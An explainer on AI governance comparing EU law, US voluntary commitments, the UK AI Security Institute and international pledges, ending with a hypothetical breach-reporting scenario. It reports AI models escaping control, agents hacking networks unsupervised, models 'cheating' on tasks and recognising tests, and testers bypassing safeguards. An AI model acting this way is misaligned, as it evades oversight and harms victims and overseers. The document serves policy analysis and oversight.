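The Trump administration's main argument against regulation is competition with China. Trump says government restrictions would make it harder for American companies to keep up, and he said he cancelled the May order because he did not want a "blocker" in the way of the US lead. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations said the administration has consistently held that regulation inherently impedes innovation.

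The argument is strongest against rules that delay releases, such as a licensing system, which some officials had publicly likened to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. It is weaker against the EU's rules, which do not require approval before a model is released. It is also unclear why safety controls would slow companies less if they were voluntary, since an audit costs much the same either way. Companies can drop a voluntary control when it becomes inconvenient, which supporters see as flexibility and critics see as the main problem.

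Speed is a better argument for voluntary commitments. The 2026 accord's first deadlines fall three months after signing, whereas the EU took more than two and a half years to go from a political deal on the AI Act to enforceable duties for model developers. Wang and colleagues add that companies under voluntary measures can try different approaches instead of choosing the one that minimises their legal risk. But the same study shows the weakness of quick promises, since companies had published evidence for only about half of the indicators by the end of 2024.

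Trump also argues that existing law is enough because agencies such as the Justice Department can act against wrongdoing. His June order told prosecutors to prioritise cases in which people use AI to break into computers. But the main federal hacking law generally requires intent, so it applies much more readily to a criminal who directs an AI agent than to a company whose agent escapes by accident. It also punishes harm after the event and does not require anyone to test a model.

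Some opponents of regulation worry more about government power than about cost. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected even to the voluntary June order, because officials would help choose which companies get early access to new models. He warned that the administration could use this power against companies it was in conflict with. The concern is reasonable, since the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, and the company sued.

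That risk is not clearly a reason to prefer voluntary arrangements. Under a published law, a company can see the criteria and challenge a decision in court, so it has more protection than under an unpublished framework with a classified test. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told AP that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and executive discretion, and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He wants officials to explain these decisions in public.

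Critics also question whether companies can police themselves. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role remains for government testing if companies set up their own evaluation systems and hire their own evaluators. AP contrasts AI with cars, for which federal officials run crash tests and publish the results. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, but the government sets the safety standards and can order a recall, whereas AI companies write their own standards under the accord.

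EU signatories also set their own limits on acceptable risk, so the two systems are closer on this point than the critics imply. In the EU, however, the Commission can demand a company's evidence, order it to reduce a risk and fine it. The accord's signatories accepted that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense, but set no date or condition for doing so.

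## How do the United Kingdom's voluntary arrangements and international pledges compare?

The United Kingdom has no general AI law. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models, often before release, but only when the developer agrees. The main international pledges, made in Seoul in 2024, in Paris in 2026 and through the G7, are also voluntary, and no authority can penalise a company for breaking them. After a serious cyber breach, a developer that had signed everything would have to report by a fixed date only to the EU and, if the damage was large enough, to California and New York.

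### Existing regulators instead of an AI law

The UK government set out its approach in a March 2023 white paper, which gave existing regulators principles, such as safety, transparency and fairness, to apply in their own fields. The Financial Conduct Authority looks at a bank's lending software, for example, and the medicines regulator looks at software that reads scans. The principles have no legal force of their own, and no regulator is responsible for the general-purpose model that both products might run on.

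In May 2024 a committee of MPs still supported working through existing regulators, according to Wired-Gov. But it worried that the regulators had too little money compared with the large developers, and it wanted the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if any regulator lacked the necessary powers.

### The Bletchley summit and the AI Security Institute

The UK hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration that recognised particular risks at the frontier of AI. The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, for which the British institute provides part of the secretariat. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which makes no policy recommendations.

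Leading developers agreed at Bletchley that governments could test their new models, and the UK set up the AI Safety Institute to do so. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. A minister told the Commons that it would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that its work did not centre on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

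The agreement soon proved unreliable. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite what the developers had agreed at the summit. The MPs wanted the next government to name the companies that refused.

Access later improved. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and published the results. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had tested more than 30 models. Its staff had bypassed the safeguards of every system they attacked, although one attack took about ten minutes on an earlier model and more than seven hours on a model released six months later.

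The institute also publishes testing software that anyone can use, and research on how models behave. It found that the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete alone was doubling every eight months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. By February 2026 it estimated the doubling time at under five months. The institute also studies what it calls "cheating", when a model breaks the rules of a task or goes beyond it. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that cheating could become more damaging and harder to detect as models improve. The difficulty of detecting it is also a problem for the institute's own tests, since Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

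The institute cannot order a company to hand over a model, disclose an incident or delay a release. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) inquiry also pointed out that if the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees, nothing obliges the company to act.

The arrangement still has value. By December 2026 the British institute had been testing models by consent for three years, while the EU's AI Office had not publicly used its power to demand access. Companies have reasons to cooperate with skilled testers who cannot fine them, and the institute's staff find flaws that the companies would want to fix anyway. But a company is most likely to refuse consent when it expects a bad result, which is also when consent matters most.

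### The bill that has not arrived

In its first King's Speech, which set out its plans for the parliamentary session, the Labour government promised in July 2024 to seek "appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. According to press reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the bill would have made companies' existing voluntary commitments binding and turned the AI Safety Institute into a body at arm's length from ministers.

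Some 20 months later, there was no bill or consultation, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026). The next King's Speech had no AI bill either, as Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) notes, though it included plans to let companies test AI products under controlled conditions.

The escapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026 renewed political interest in the subject. In September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and this one had no government backing, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

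The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made a more practical proposal on 18 November, asking for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session and a regulator separate from the institute. That regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and prohibit a release, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee also wants safety assessments to be independently scrutinised before high-risk systems go into use. EU law doesn't require this scrutiny before release. The UK currently has no rules on this point, but would have stricter ones than the EU if the proposal became law.

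Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, has so far emphasised international agreement. He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI while the UK chairs the group in 2027. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs about a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026). CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the letter's conclusion that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though the institute said it was highly uncertain.

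10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the measures he announced, including a cabinet committee on AI. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The list does not include a frontier AI bill, so the 2024 promise was still unfulfilled in December 2026.

The closest substitute is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government tabled on 19 October and Parliament had not finally passed by the start of December. Commentators disagree about its reach. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers could inspect and test any AI developer in the world whose model an energy company or data centre relies on. Miller describes in *Cyber security* a power to gather information when an AI agent causes an incident through a "loss of oversight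 or control". He adds that when an MP asked for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her. Much will depend on the secondary legislation and the industry consultation that Telecompaper expects to follow, according to *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

Smith argues against such powers on the grounds that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and cannot risk putting off their makers. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. These figures support her argument less than she suggests. The UK had no law on frontier models, so something else must explain its 7%, perhaps data protection rules or commercial choices. At most, the EU's extra rules, of which the AI Act is only one, explain the remaining four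 percentage points.

### The Seoul commitments

The UK and South Korea held the second summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and four more joined later. The 20 signatories include the largest American developers, Mistral, G42, the South Korean companies Naver and Samsung, and three Chinese developers. Meta and Nvidia signed these commitments but have not signed the EU Code.

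Each company promised to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before training and release;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them enough;
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds, and what it would do if a model reached them;
- "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds;
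- publish a safety framework covering these points by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Companies set the thresholds themselves, though they may consult their home governments and others. Signatories may omit information from the published version if it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. They pledged to share more detail with trusted parties, including their home governments.

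Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver and OpenAI had published frameworks by the end of 2024. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in the days before or during the Paris summit, although xAI's was a draft. Nvidia's framework brought the total to 12 by March 2025.

METR's list still had 12 names in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. It had no framework from 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Z.ai or the Technology Innovation Institute, an Emirati research centre. Eight of the 20 signatories had therefore missed a deadline they had publicly accepted, and none faced a penalty. Some may have had little to write about because they no longer trained models near the frontier.

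The promise about thresholds is the most important one and the hardest to check. Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. A company with a vague threshold can always claim that its model has not crossed it, and so never has to act on its promise not to deploy. Several companies also say that they "may consider" a pause, which is weaker than what they agreed to in Seoul.

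Even so, the commitments had more effect than most pledges. They gave companies one concrete task and a deadline, and six companies published on that date or just before it. California later made publication a legal duty for large developers.

### The G7 code and the OECD's reporting scheme

The G7 published its International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems in October 2023, under Japan's presidency, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. Companies do not sign the code. It lists 11 actions, including testing models internally and externally, publicly reporting their limits, sharing information about incidents, securing model weights and marking AI-generated content. Each country can encourage these actions in its own way.

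The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, opened a reporting scheme for the code in February 2025. Companies answer a questionnaire about their practices, and the OECD publishes the answers so that readers can compare them, but it does not check whether they are true. Companies are meant to update their answers every year.

The first 20 reports appeared in April 2025. They came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, nine Japanese companies, several small businesses and a South Korean preparatory school. Meta, Mistral and xAI did not submit reports.

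Organisations in the scheme all answer the same questions in public, which does not happen under the EU Code or the Seoul commitments. Readers can therefore see that one company describes outside testing in detail while another writes two sentences about it. But the reports mostly describe policies in general terms, and a company can answer fully without saying how any particular model performed. The most useful comparison would be with the companies that chose not to take part.

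### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron presented the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed it (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

The Call's signatories promise to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. It adds almost nothing to the testing promises of a company that has already signed the EU Code. Its one useful addition is the shared alerts, because companies report incidents under the EU Code to the EU and its member states, and a Canadian regulator has no right to see those reports. But without a deadline or an agreed definition of a serious incident,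 each signatory can decide for itself when to send an alert.

### The three systems side by side

| | EU Code | US federal commitments | UK and Seoul arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Independent experts chosen by the AI Office | The White House, with the companies | The UK and South Korean governments, with the companies; the institute agrees access with each developer |
| Legal duty behind the promise | Yes, in the AI Act | None | None |
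| Reports to government | Full Framework, Model Reports and incident reports | None required | None required; companies undertake to share more detail with trusted parties |
| Outside testing | Independent evaluators for each systemic risk, with exceptions | Outside experts (2023), an outside auditor of safety controls (2026), and government tests by agreement | Government tests by agreement; Seoul signatories consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" |
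| Publication | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Reports on models' abilities and limits (2023) and plans for safety controls (2026) | A safety framework, with sensitive parts removed |
| Consequence of breach | Fines, if the company has also broken the Act | None, unless a false claim misleads consumers | None beyond bad publicity |

The EU's advantage is greatest in the information the government receives and its power to act on it. The Seoul commitments give the public a firmer promise than the EU Code does, because signatories agreed to publish a framework, whereas the Code requires only a summary where necessary.

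### What a company that signed everything owes after a breach

Suppose that Alder, the invented company from the incident-reporting example, has signed the EU Code, both sets of White House promises, the Seoul commitments and the Paris Call. It also reports to the OECD and lets the British institute test its models. Anthropic and OpenAI have done all of this. Suppose also that Alder's revenue and latest model are large enough for the main duties under the California and New York laws to apply.

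On Monday 1 March 2027, Alder learns that an agent running on that model broke into a logistics company's network with no human supervising it. The model has been on sale for months in the EU, the UK and the US, and the company operates in all three. The attack injured nobody and the systems recovered, but the losses exceed $1 billion.

| Who | What Alder owes | By when | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
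| New York | A report to the Department of Financial Services | 4 March | State law, 72 hours |
| EU | A first report to the AI Office, then updates every four weeks until Alder resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of that | 6 March for the first report | The AI Act requires a report "without undue delay", and the Code sets five days |
| California | A report to the Office of Emergency Services | 16 March | State law, 15 days |
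| US federal government | Nothing by law; the White House has asked for immediate disclosure | No date | Request |
| UK | Nothing | No date | None |
| Paris Call signatories | An alert | No date | Promise |

Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force made the federal request in October 2026, calling on companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. The ten federal practices published a week later would not help here because they do not cover released models.

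Alder's reporting duties to California and New York depend on the size of the loss. In California, a cyberattack by an unsupervised model counts as a catastrophic risk if it causes more than $1 billion in damage, or kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The same probably holds in New York. If the losses were $40 million, Alder would probably have to report only to the EU. If the attack had instead created an imminent danger to life, California would expect a report within 24 hours, by 2 March.

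Alder would have to consider another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, only if customers install its agent as software and the attack involved a flaw in that software. Since September 2026 the Act has required makers of digital products to warn the authorities within 24 hours if attackers are exploiting a flaw in the product, and to send a fuller notification within 72 hours. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that standalone cloud services generally fall outside it.

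If the model had escaped during a test inside Alder, the EU deadline would be open to dispute, for the reasons lawyers are already arguing about in the cases of OpenAI and Anthropic. Alder's promise to report under the Code would still stand. California's deadline would also still apply, because the state's definition covers a model's development as well as its release.

The British government would probably first hear about the breach from the victim. A company that loses personal data normally has 72 hours to tell the Information Commissioner's Office. Once the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is in force, essential services, data centres and managed IT providers will have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers also plan to make medium and large businesses report ransomware within 72 hours, according to Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools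 and councils*. These rules generally would not require Alder, the model's developer, to explain why its agent attacked anyone. The government said in October that it would look at how to identify and report near misses involving AI agents, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), but it had not yet proposed requiring developers to do so.
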